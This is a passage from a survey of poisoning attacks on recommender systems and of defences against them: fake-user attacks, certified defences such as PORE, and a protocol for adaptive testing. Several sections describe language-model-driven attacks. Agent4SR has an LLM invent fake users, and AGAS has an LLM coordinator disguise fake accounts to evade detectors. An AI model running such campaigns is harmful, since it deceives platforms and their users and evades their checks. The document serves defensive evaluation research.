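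DLDA doesn't tune the fake users against the private recommender, but it still relies on that model's embeddings. With 1% fake users and five unpopular targets on MovieLens-1M, DLDA's top-fifty hit ratio on LightGCN was 0.30% (about 18 people), compared with 0.22% (about 13) for random fillers and 0.02% (about one) for the clean system. The difference between DLDA and random fillers was much larger on data from Douban, a Chinese review site, where the hit ratio on the EGCF recommender was 1.82% with DLDA and 0.03% with random fillers.

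Qiao and colleagues measured how unusual the fake users looked on MovieLens-100K. One measure was the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a user lies from the average, allowing for the normal spread in each direction. This distance averaged 1.13 for fake users and 1.63 for real ones, so a filter that removes outliers would remove real users first.

But the fake users were unusually typical. The variance of their distances was 0.029, compared with 0.345 for real users, so a detector designed to find groups of such accounts might catch them. The test included only about nine fake users, and it compared anomaly scores without measuring how much of the attack's effect would remain after a detector removed accounts.

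#### Asking a language model to play the user

Agent4SR, an attack described in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, doesn't need a surrogate model or anyone's ratings. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, to describe the target item and invent a person who would like it. A second prompt checks that match. The language model then picks items from batches the recommender displays and rates them as that person would, using a memory of its earlier choices. It can also write reviews that mention features the items share with the target.

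The attack beat random fillers in all six tests on recommenders that use only ratings, with fake users equal to 5% of real ones. On Amazon car products, the top-ten hit ratio on one form of matrix factorisation was 6.18% with the attack, compared with 1.21% with random fillers. An attack that picked fillers at random from the most popular tenth of the catalogue reached only 0.85%, so popularity probably doesn't explain the result, even though the simulated system displayed popular items more often.

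Agent4SR wasn't always the most effective attack. On pet supplies, it reached 9.34% of users on the same type of recommender, while an attack that gives popular items the highest rating and random fillers the lowest reached 11.60%. The effects were also much smaller on recommenders that use review text. On one of these, Agent4SR reached 1.12% of users in the book data, compared with 0.41% for an attack that uses random fillers.

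Gu and colleagues tried two detectors, including FAP, and both had their lowest precision and recall on Agent4SR's fake users. A more capable language model might produce more convincing users, but the study didn't test that.

#### Promoting a second item first

IndirectAD, the low-budget attack by Mao and colleagues, still uses a WRMF surrogate but makes the task easier by promoting the target through a second item, the trigger. To choose the trigger, the attacker runs one round of optimisation for each candidate item and picks the one that lowers the attack loss most. The fake users rate both the trigger and the target, and the attack optimises the rest of their profiles to promote the two together. If the recommender starts showing the trigger to real users, the link between the two items should lead it to recommend the target too.

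On Amazon books, IndirectAD with ten fake users got the target into the top twenty for 1.14% of a chosen group of real users with similar tastes, while the Rev attack reached none. With five fake users, IndirectAD reached 0.38%. The reported percentages are all multiples of 0.0952%, which suggests a group of 1,050 people, so IndirectAD reached about 12 people with ten fake users and four with five.

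Rev may not be as weak as that comparison suggests. With randomly chosen target users and ten fake accounts, it reached no users in one test on the book data but 0.31% in another with the same victim model. IndirectAD reached 0.40% and 0.74% in those tests. On MovieLens-1M, the smallest budget, a single fake user, raised WRMF's hit ratio from 5.82% to 6.20%, but the ratio without an attack differed by more than this increase between two experiments.

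Mao and colleagues also built a detector that scores users by how often their items occur together in the data. They measured it by AUC, the chance that a random fake user gets a higher suspicion score than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector's AUC was 0.72 against IndirectAD and 0.60 against Rev. When only 30% of the fake users had both the trigger and the target, the AUC against IndirectAD fell to 0.61, but the attack's hit ratio also fell, from 0.74% to 0.40%.

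FAP failed as a defence against IndirectAD. Its AUC was at most 0.22, which means that it usually gave real users higher suspicion scores than fake ones. An AUC that far below 0.5 also means that the scores separate the two groups, but in the wrong order. Reversing the scores would give an AUC of at least 0.78, but a defender would need to know in advance to do this for IndirectAD.

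## Guarantees that hold for any fake profile

How well the defences described so far worked depended on the attack, so success against one kind of filler item did not reliably predict success against another. A certified defence has a proof that its output can change only by a limited amount, whatever the attacker does within a stated budget. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the first such proof for recommenders under data poisoning. Its limit depends on the number of fake users, not on what they rate, so it is the same for random and optimised fillers. An earlier certificate, in *Certifiable Robustness to Discrete Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), covered altered inputs to one type of model, not fake users.

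### Voting among small recommenders

PORE works with any recommendation algorithm:

1. Pick $s$ users at random from the data, which may include fake users, and train a "base" recommender on their ratings alone.
2. For each user in that subset, count the base recommender's top item as one vote. Users outside the subset get no vote from it.
3. Repeat this with many random subsets. The default is 100,000.
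4. Recommend to each user the $N$ items with the most votes, where $N$ is normally 10.

In slides that accompany the paper, Jia and colleagues give an example with four real users, one fake user and subsets of two users. Without a defence, the fake user changes the third user's recommendation from item 1 to item 2. With PORE, the third user appears in three of the four subsets drawn. Two of those three exclude the fake user and each gives a vote for item 1. The other includes the fake user and gives a vote for item 2, so PORE still recommends item 1.

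The chance that a random pair from those five users contains no fake is 4/5 × 3/4, or 60%. With $n$ real users and $e$ fake ones, the chance for a subset of $s$ users is

$$\binom{n}{s}\Big/\binom{n+e}{s}$$

MovieLens-100K has 943 users, and Jia and colleagues used subsets of 200. If an attacker adds one fake user, 79% of the subsets contain no fake users. That share falls to about 31% with five fake users and 9% with ten. Huang and colleagues added 47 in their largest attack, which would leave only about one subset in 54,000 without a fake user, or about two of the 100,000 subsets.

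### From clean votes to a guarantee

The proof assumes that the attacker fully controls the vote of every subset containing a fake user. Let $f$ be the fraction of subsets including a particular real user that contain no fake users. If an item gets a share $v$ of that user's votes without an attack, it keeps at least $fv$ under attack. The attacker can distribute the remaining $1-f$ of the votes freely.

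The guarantee protects a chosen set of items, such as the ones the user would have been recommended without an attack. To leave fewer than $r$ of them in the top $N$, the attacker has to lift at least $N-r+1$ other items above the protected item with the $r$-th most votes. With one vote per base recommender, this is impossible if

$$f v_r > \min_{1\le c\le N-r+1}\frac{fV_c+(1-f)}{c}$$

Here $v_r$ is that protected item's share of the votes without an attack, and $V_c$ is the sum of the shares of the weakest $c$ items among the $N-r+1$ strongest other items. The right-hand side is an upper bound on how high the attacker can lift all of these items at once. The largest $r$ that meets the condition is the number of protected items that are certain to stay.

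Suppose a MovieLens-100K user's votes are 60% for film A, 25% for film B and 1.5% for each of ten other films. With three fake users, $f$ is 49%, so B keeps at least 12.3% of the votes. To displace B, the attacker needs nine of the other films above it, but can't lift all nine above 6.4%, so both A and B stay. With six fake users, $f$ is 24%. B may keep only 6.1%, and the attacker could lift nine films to 8.8%, so only A is certain to stay.

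Training a recommender on every possible subset is infeasible, so PORE estimates the vote shares from the subsets it draws and allows for sampling error. With the default settings, the chance that the calculated $r$ is wrong for any user is at most 0.1%.

### Certified results on MovieLens

In their experiments, Jia and colleagues protected the films each user had rated in held-out data. The guaranteed $r$ therefore sets a minimum for precision, the share of recommended films that are among the held-out ones.

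*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compares PORE with its own certified method on MovieLens-100K. The table converts the paper's certified precision into the average number of matching films among ten recommendations. The first row shows the result without an attack, and the other rows show guaranteed minimums.

| Fake users | Share of real users | PORE | Node-aware bi-smoothing |
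|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.03 | 2.09 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.15 | 0.18 |

With three fake users, PORE guarantees a little over a quarter of its ordinary precision. With ten, it guarantees an average of 0.15 films per user, so at least 85% of users have no guaranteed film.

The newer method does better partly because it assumes a weaker attacker. PORE allows each fake user to rate all 1,682 films, while node-aware bi-smoothing allows only ten ratings each. Bi-smoothing randomly deletes whole users and individual ratings, so a fake user has no effect if either step removes all of its ratings. If it deletes 90% of users and 80% of the remaining ratings, the chance of removing all the ratings from ten fake users is 39%, compared with 35% if it deletes only users. But Fang and colleagues' influential-user attack used 20 fillers per fake user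 and Huang and colleagues' DP attack used 30, so this guarantee wouldn't cover either. A platform that enforced the ten-rating limit would also exclude most of its real users' data, since the average MovieLens-100K user has rated 106 films.

#### Certified budgets and attack budgets

Attack studies typically add fake users equal to 0.5% to 5% of the real ones. PORE's formula sets an upper limit on how many fake users its guarantee can cover. The easiest user to protect is one for whom every clean subset votes for the same held-out film. To push that film out of the top ten, the attacker needs ten other films with at least as many votes, which is possible once fewer than one in eleven of the user's subsets are clean. On MovieLens-100K with subsets of 200, that happens with 11 fake users, so the guarantee can cover at most 10, or 1.1%. On MovieLens-1M, which has 6,040 users, Jia and colleagues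 used subsets of 500, and the limit is 27 fake users, or 0.45%. The guarantee can therefore cover only the low end of the usual range on MovieLens-100K, and on MovieLens-1M its limit is just below that range.

Smaller subsets would raise the limit. By the same calculation, subsets on any large platform could have at most about 240 users for a 1% attack and about 50 for a 5% attack. A recommender trained on 50 people's ratings would have no ratings for most items in a large catalogue.

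#### Accuracy without an attack

In these tests, voting reduces accuracy only slightly when there is no attack. Jia and colleagues tried PORE with BPR and with item-based recommendation, which predicts a user's ratings from their ratings of similar items. The table gives precision in the top ten without an attack.

| Data | Item-based | Item-based with PORE | BPR | BPR with PORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
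| MovieLens-100K | 33.1% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| MovieLens-1M | 27.0% | 26.3% | 32.4% | 36.3% |

These results used subsets of 300 users on MovieLens-100K and 1,000 on MovieLens-1M, larger than the default subsets used for the certified results. With the larger subsets, the limits above would drop from 10 fake users to 6 on MovieLens-100K and from 27 to 13 on MovieLens-1M. However, Jia and colleagues report that accuracy without an attack was similar across the subset sizes they tried.

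### What it implies about one promoted item

Jia and colleagues stated the guarantee for untargeted attacks, which try to make recommendations worse in general. A promotion attack only needs to get its target item into one place on each list. Even if PORE guaranteed that every user would keep nine of their ten original recommendations, the target could take the remaining place on every list and reach a hit ratio of 100%. The guarantee rules the target out only if all ten original items are certain to stay and the target isn't one of them.

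The same reasoning about votes gives only a weak guarantee for a single target item. With one vote per base recommender, the tenth item on a user's list can have at most 10% of the votes. On MovieLens-100K, a single fake user appears in 21% of the subsets that include a given real user. If the recommenders trained on those subsets all vote for the target, it gets onto the list, so PORE's default settings can't rule out even a one-account attack.

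Letting each base recommender vote for ten items strengthens the guarantee. In the best case, all the clean subsets vote for the same ten items and never for the target. The target then stays off the list as long as more than half of that user's subsets are clean. This holds for up to 2 fake users on MovieLens-100K and 8 on MovieLens-1M, but a 1% attack would use 9 and 60, respectively.

Jia and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work. They suggest that a useful guarantee would limit how many real users can be shown the target item, giving a certified maximum for the hit ratio.

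The calculation also needs ratings that contain no fake users, because it starts from the votes without an attack. A platform that is already under attack may not have such data. The guarantee also holds real users' ratings fixed when comparing recommendations with and without the fake users. But on a live platform, people may click on a promoted item because they were shown it, and the next round of training would treat those clicks as genuine.

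Bose and Lessard (2025) point out in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* that most certificates against poisoning assume the attacker changes the data once, before training. Their certificates cover attackers who watch a model learn and adjust the poisoned data during training. Their motivation was models that learn from human feedback, not recommenders.

### The cost of training thousands of recommenders

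PORE needs its default of 100,000 base recommenders mainly for the guarantee. Jia and colleagues found that far fewer were enough for good recommendations without an attack, but that adding more made the estimated vote shares more precise and the guarantees stronger. The base recommenders can train in parallel, and the total training time grows in proportion to both their number and the subset size. On MovieLens-1M, they train on 50 million user profiles in total, about 8,300 times the number of users. For the larger MovieLens-10M data, Jia and colleagues trained only 1,000 base recommenders, on 5,000 users each.

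The computation required grows quickly with the number of users because each user gets votes only from the subsets that include them. A MovieLens-1M user appears in about 8,300 of the 100,000 subsets. On a platform with a million users and subsets of 240 users, each user would appear in about 24 of 100,000 subsets. Giving each user 8,300 votes would take more than 34 million base recommenders.

Fixed groups might need less computation than random subsets. *AuditVotes* (2025) describes this approach for graph classification, where each malicious node appears in only one group and so can affect only one vote. With 100 groups, ten fake accounts could affect at most ten votes. The approach would need to change for recommendations, because a real user in only one group would also get votes from only one model. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness would also remain, because more groups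 mean less data in each.

### The guarantee and the measured result

A certified result is a minimum, so the real system may do much better. PORE's proof assumes that the attacker fully controls a base recommender once its subset includes one fake user, even if that user is one of 200. In practice, fake users often have far less influence. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, adding 1% fake users to an undefended recommender usually put each target on fewer than 1% of users' lists.

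Jia and colleagues report only certified values for PORE under attack, so their experiments don't show the gap between guaranteed and actual performance. Lai and colleagues measured this gap for a different task, classifying research papers in the Cora-ML network. When they used an existing attack to add 10 fake nodes, one version of their method was guaranteed to classify 53.3% of the test papers correctly and actually classified 77.8% correctly. With 50 fake nodes, the guarantee fell to 2.1%, but measured accuracy was still 76.2%.

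The high measured accuracy doesn't prove that the guarantee is too pessimistic, because the attack may have been weak. The same attack lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy only from 81.6% to 76.4%. The worst possible accuracy lies between the guaranteed value and the lowest value any attack has produced. A stronger attack or a tighter proof would narrow that range. Empirical robust training, such as APR or VAT, provides only measured results, with no guaranteed minimum.

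### Certificates for other kinds of manipulation

Two recommender papers from 2026 offer or test formal guarantees, but neither covers fake profiles that promote an item. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) protects the ranking of newly uploaded videos, which nobody has watched yet, against creators who edit the cover, title and hashtags to rank higher. Its method scores a new video mainly from its footage, with any text masked out, and limits how much the cover and title can add to the score. This limit holds for every possible edit and gives a guarantee for each user's final list.

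On the MicroLens-100K dataset, the method reduced the rise in rank from such edits by 81%. It also recommended new videos more accurately, raising recall in the top hundred from 11.3% to 17.0%. Unlike PORE, it gives a guarantee about a single promoted item, but it assumes that the creator can't control other accounts or add interactions.

Another kind of guarantee limits the share of unwanted items in recommendations. The recommender uses clicks on a "Not Interested" button to decide how strictly to filter. In *With a Little Help From My Friends*, De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026) used data from the video platform Kuaishou to simulate a coordinated 1% of users falsely marking items as unwanted, which made the filter stricter. The guarantee still held, and the limit on unwanted items became tighter, but the ranking quality of everyone else's recommendations fell by up to 20%. Setting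 a separate filter threshold for each user reduced the damage.

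## Testing a defence against an attacker who adapts to it

Certificates cover only small attack budgets, so most defences have to rely on test results, which depend on how hard the tester tried to break the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker builds after the defence is complete, knowing how the defence works. Only the threat model, which states what the attacker can know and do, limits the attack.

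### Four levels of test

| Level | What the attacker does | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random fillers | Adds fake users who rate randomly picked items | The defence can handle fake users with no consistent taste |
| Undefended surrogate | Optimises fake users on a private recommender that lacks the defence | It withstands a capable attacker who doesn't know about it |
| Defended surrogate | Optimises them again with the defence built into the private recommender | It withstands an attacker who knows its design but can't see the real system's parameters |
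| Live feedback | Also watches what the real system recommends, and adjusts the fake users | It withstands an attacker who can correct the surrogate's mistakes |

When a defence passes a test, the result applies only to the attacks, budgets and data used in that test. Most of the results for StDenoise, APR, VAT and PDR come from attackers who used an undefended surrogate model or no surrogate. MetaC is a rare example of an attack designed for a particular defence, GraphRfi.

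A defence that passes a harder test can still fail an easier one, because random filler items sometimes work better than optimised ones. An attacker who knows the defence can choose random fillers, so an adaptive test should include simple attacks and report whichever attack works best.

### VAT's adaptive test

Zhang and colleagues tested VAT, their method of varying the perturbation for each user, against an adaptive version of the DP attack. The table shows the percentage of users who had a given target in their top fifty under the adaptive and ordinary attacks, for matrix factorisation on the Gowalla check-ins.

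| Defence | Ordinary DP | Adaptive DP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201% | 0.201% |
| Best of the other defences | 0.034% | 0.049% |
| VAT | 0.028% | 0.033% |

VAT's lead over the next-best defence grew from 17% against the ordinary attack to 33% against the adaptive one. By that measure, VAT did better against the adaptive attack, as Zhang and colleagues report. But the hit ratio under VAT rose slightly, from about eight users per target to about ten. This increase is smaller than the spread reported for the ordinary attack, so adapting the attack may have made no difference.

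The paper doesn't explain how the attack was changed, or whether each defence was tested against a version adapted to it. The obvious change would be to use VAT when training the poison model from which the DP attack takes its fillers. Even then, the attack would not calculate how each filler affects the recommender after VAT training, so it could miss more effective fake profiles.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the adaptive attack was weak. On the same data and model, random fillers reached about 36 users per target under VAT, while the adaptive attack reached ten. An attacker who knew about VAT could have used random fillers instead. The test shows that adapting the DP attack gained little, but it doesn't show how well VAT would resist a good adaptive attack.

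#### The attack that "cannot be adaptive"

Zhang and colleagues did not adapt the Rev attack, which they say "cannot be adaptive" because it depends closely on the loss function. But a tester could change that loss function. Rev works backwards through the surrogate's training updates, and those updates could include VAT's perturbations.

This would be difficult because VAT calculates each perturbation from a gradient, and differentiating through that step takes more memory and time. A tester could work backwards through fewer updates, or treat the perturbations as constants when computing the gradient. Either shortcut would make the attack less exact, but it would still partly account for VAT.

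Rev also ran out of memory on the MIND news data, even without adaptation, probably because its loss compares the target with every other item for every real user. MIND has 141,920 users and 36,214 items, so this requires about 5.1 billion scores, or 21 gigabytes at four bytes each. Processing users in batches or using a sample of them would reduce the memory needed.

Without the missing results, we don't know how well VAT defends against Rev on MIND. A real attacker might have a more powerful computer. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of defences for language models, assumes that attackers have a large amount of computing power, because its aim is to test whether a defence works, not how many resources an attacker needs to break it. Zhang and colleagues' later paper on PamaCF, *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, had the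 same memory problem.

### What happened in image classification

Researchers who defend image classifiers ran into the problem of weak adaptive tests earlier. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They then attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost all of these defences had already been tested against adaptive attacks, but the new attacks got past all thirteen and brought accuracy well below what the original papers had claimed.

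Their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Some earlier testers had taken an attack that broke a previous defence and reused it unchanged on the new one. Others had optimised a loss that was a poor measure of the attack's success, so the attack could fail even if the optimiser found the best possible value.

One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a neural network and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to an image then make the output jump, so gradient-based attacks have no useful direction to follow. These attacks can fail even when another search method could find images that fool the network.

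StDenoise's threshold could mislead a tester in the same way, because small changes to a fake profile usually have no effect until the filter suddenly deletes an interaction. To get around this, Tramèr and colleagues describe running the real defence but using a smooth approximation of the step that has no useful gradient when calculating the gradient. For defences with random components, such as PORE's random subsets, an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

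The same mistakes have appeared in other fields. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studied defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training images. Researchers had kept testing these defences with fixed attacks, and simple adaptive changes to the attacks recovered substantially more private information against most of the defences.

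### Copying real users to evade a detector

Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026), in *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection*, applied a similar lesson to recommenders. They trained detectors on LightGCN user embeddings and tested them on MovieLens-1M. The detectors' AUC was between 0.936 and 1 for fake users made by fixed rules or neural networks.

They then copied the full histories of real users and added one to three target items to each copy. The AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51, no better than guessing. LightGCN's embeddings depend on which items a user has rated, and the copies had almost the same items as the originals. Swarup and colleagues prove that no detector can beat chance if it uses only a representation in which fake and real users are indistinguishable.

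The copies were still easy to find in the raw data. Swarup and colleagues compared each user's list of items with everyone else's and recorded the highest Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. Using this as the suspicion score gave an AUC between 0.92 and 0.97 across the four copying attacks they tried.

Adding this check creates a new defence, which needs a new adaptive test. If a fake user copies all 100 of a real user's items and adds three targets, the similarity between them is 100/103, or 0.97. An attacker who knew about the check could instead take 50 items from each of two 100-item users with no items in common, which would reduce the similarity to either one to 50/153, or 0.33. Infmix already blends real profiles in a similar way. Blending might make the fake users easier for the LightGCN detectors to spot,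 so the tester would have to run both checks against the same attack.

The collapse was also more severe on MovieLens-1M than on other data. On Amazon's musical instrument data, the AUC under a copying attack was still 0.81. Swarup and colleagues measured detection but not how many people saw the target, so the results don't show how well the copies would promote an item.

### An attacker who watches the recommendations

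In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who gets feedback. Their attack, AGAS, uses a language model to coordinate a group of fake users over 18 rounds. Some users promote the target, some rate ordinary items as cover, and others do nothing for a while.

After each round, the coordinator checks how the target ranks in the lists shown to fake users who haven't rated it, and tracks what share of the group's ratings the system accepts. If that share drops without an obvious alert, the coordinator assumes that the platform may be quietly filtering the group, and switches some fake users to activity that disguises their purpose.

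For unpopular targets on MovieLens-100K, AGAS reached a top-ten hit ratio of 4.0% on matrix factorisation, compared with 0.41% for random fillers and 1.36% for the best of the other attacks. It also evaded five detectors, one of which classified only 38.5% of accounts correctly, worse than random guessing.

This is still an offline test. Nguyen and colleagues built the fake data using simulated feedback, then trained the recommenders from scratch to measure the result. They ran the detectors separately, so the hit ratios don't show what would happen on a platform that removed flagged accounts during the attack. A live attack would also be slower. In the simulation, AGAS took about 24 minutes to get a target into the top ten, but 18 rounds would take at least 18 days on a platform that retrains once a day.

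The result also depends on the language model. In one comparison, AGAS reached 4.15% with Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, and 2.24% with the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. A defence that passes this test may need retesting when better models come out.

### A concrete protocol

A test that covers these problems could run as follows:

1. Write down the threat model, including how many items a fake user may rate and what the attacker knows.
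2. Tune the defence on some attacks, such as random and DP, and keep others, such as Rev and the influential-user attack, for the final test. Then fix the defence's settings.
3. Choose popular and unpopular targets, and measure how often each appears in recommendations without an attack.
4. Run every attack with and without the defence, at budgets of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%.
5. Build the complete defence into the attacker's surrogate and optimise the fake users again.
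6. Check that the optimisation has finished.
7. Repeat the attack and the training of the recommender with different random seeds.
8. Report the average and the worst result, along with the quality of ordinary recommendations.

If the defender changes the defence after seeing the results, the final test has become part of the tuning. The new version needs to be tested against another adaptive attack and, ideally, other attacks that the defender hasn't used.

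With five attacks, five budgets, two groups of targets and five repeats, the tester has to train the defended recommender 250 times. Matrix factorisation with PDR took roughly two minutes to train on the YelpCHI data, so 250 runs at that speed would take a little over eight hours. Optimising the attacks would take longer, since each one trains its own surrogates.

#### Popular and unpopular targets

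*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* shows why the protocol needs both popular and unpopular targets, and a measurement without an attack. On MovieLens-1M with a BPR recommender, the paper's SharpAP attack raised the top-twenty hit ratio from 4.67% to 7.62% for popular targets and from 0.29% to 0.48% for unpopular ones. Both are increases of roughly two-thirds, but the attack reached about 177 more people with popular targets and only 11 more with unpopular ones. Testing only unpopular targets would therefore miss most of the people affected. Testing popular targets without measuring the unattacked system would attribute to the attack recommendations that the system would have made anyway.

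#### Average and worst case

The defence that works best on average can be worse against the strongest attack. For matrix factorisation on Gowalla, the hit ratio across Zhang and colleagues' four ordinary attacks averages 0.170% with APR and 0.173% with GraphRfi, but the highest is 0.261% with APR and 0.206% with GraphRfi. APR therefore looks marginally better on average but worse against an attacker who picks the most effective attack. These differences are small compared with the spread, so they illustrate the problem but don't show which defence is better.

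*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends taking the most successful attack for each image and then averaging over the images. For a recommender, the equivalent is taking the best attack for each target item. Suppose one attack reaches 1% of users with film A and 5% with film B, and another reaches 4% and 2%. Both average 3%, but an attacker who picks the better one for each film averages 4.5%. Taking the best attack for each user would be misleading, because all users get recommendations from the same poisoned model, so the attacker can't choose a different attack for each user.

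#### Has the attack finished optimising?

An attack can fail because the tester stopped it too early. The tester should plot the attacker's loss, then double the number of steps and try several random starting points. If the hit ratio keeps rising, the attack isn't finished. If the loss falls but the hit ratio doesn't rise, the loss is probably a poor stand-in for the attacker's goal.

The tester can start one run of the adaptive attack from the best fake users found so far, and keep them if the run finds nothing better. This guarantees that the attack does at least as well on the surrogate as those users did. The tester can also try a very large number of fake users, such as one for every real user. If the attack still fails, it probably has a bug, or its surrogate may be too different from the victim model.

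#### Repeating the right parts

Repeated runs should vary everything that could change the result. Swarup and colleagues repeated their tests with eight random seeds, but the seeds affected only the detector. Each set of runs used the same trained LightGCN model, so the reported spread doesn't include variation from retraining the recommender. A tester should also vary the targets, since a few easy ones can raise the average.

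### What the evaluation libraries provide

Two open-source libraries can do part of this work. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) built *RecAD* to fix the unfair comparisons that result when papers prepare data differently, use different attack settings or don't release their code. It combines datasets, attacks, defences and victim models in one system, records the settings and evaluates both attacks and defences. Testers can choose how much of the data the attacker sees, so they can easily compare full and partial knowledge.

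The second library, ShillingREC, comes with the 2024 review *Towards Robust Recommendation*. It collects common attacks and recommenders so that researchers can compare them under the same conditions. The review uses it to evaluate basic attacks and recommendation models, so it is more useful for tests at the random-filler and undefended-surrogate levels than for adaptive tests.

RecAD describes a defence mainly as a filter that removes fake users before the recommender trains. This works for testing the filter against existing attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker has to account for the filter while optimising the fake users, and the best way to do that depends on the filter. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single attack would have worked against all thirteen defences they evaluated and that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A library like RecAD can standardise the data,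 budgets and measurements, but someone still has to study each defence and design an attack for it.

### Is a well-informed attacker realistic?

Adaptive tests often give the attacker more knowledge than a real one is likely to have. According to *Spattack* (2025), which presents an attack on recommenders trained across users' devices, earlier attacks need all or much of the interaction data, but this data is often private or spread over many devices. The 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues describes attackers who usually know little about the algorithm or its training data, have limited money and need to avoid detection. A platform that prepares for an attacker with full knowledge might accept worse recommendations to stop an attack that nobody could carry out.

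Kerckhoffs's principle, from an 1883 work on military codes, says that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. *The Attacker Moves Second* applies this to testing by assuming that the attacker knows the design, so that a defence can't score well just because the attacker didn't know how it worked. Keeping a recommender defence secret may also be hard. Zhang and colleagues have published VAT's code, for example, so an attacker who suspects that a platform uses it can run a copy.

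However, Kerckhoffs's principle allows a secret key. In a recommender, the random seeds and any private user data are more like a key than a design. A fair test can therefore reveal the algorithm, the defence and its settings, hide the seeds, and vary how much of the data the attacker sees. This answers much of the objection while still assuming that the attacker knows about the defence.

Attackers also need less knowledge than the objection implies. *Towards Robust Recommendation* lists 22 attacks or pairs of attacks, and only four need the victim model's trained parameters. Nearly all need data from the target platform, but a small part is often enough. The DP attack was only slightly less effective when the attacker saw just 30% of the ratings, DLDA used a quarter of the data, and Agent4SR needed no users' ratings.

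These results show that hiding the model and most of the ratings isn't enough to stop an optimised attack. However, none of the attackers optimised their fake users against a defence, so the results don't measure how well someone with partial data could adapt to one.

*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) argues that because existing attacks are impractical, tests that use them may make recommenders look safer than they are. For example, many attacks create only ratings, but some recommenders also use reviews. A realistic attacker might therefore write fake reviews, which these tests leave out.

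Testers can run the adaptive attack several times, giving the attacker all the data, 30% of it, or none. A defence that works only when the attacker can't see the data may suit a news site that keeps its readers' clicks private, but not a shop whose ratings anyone can download.
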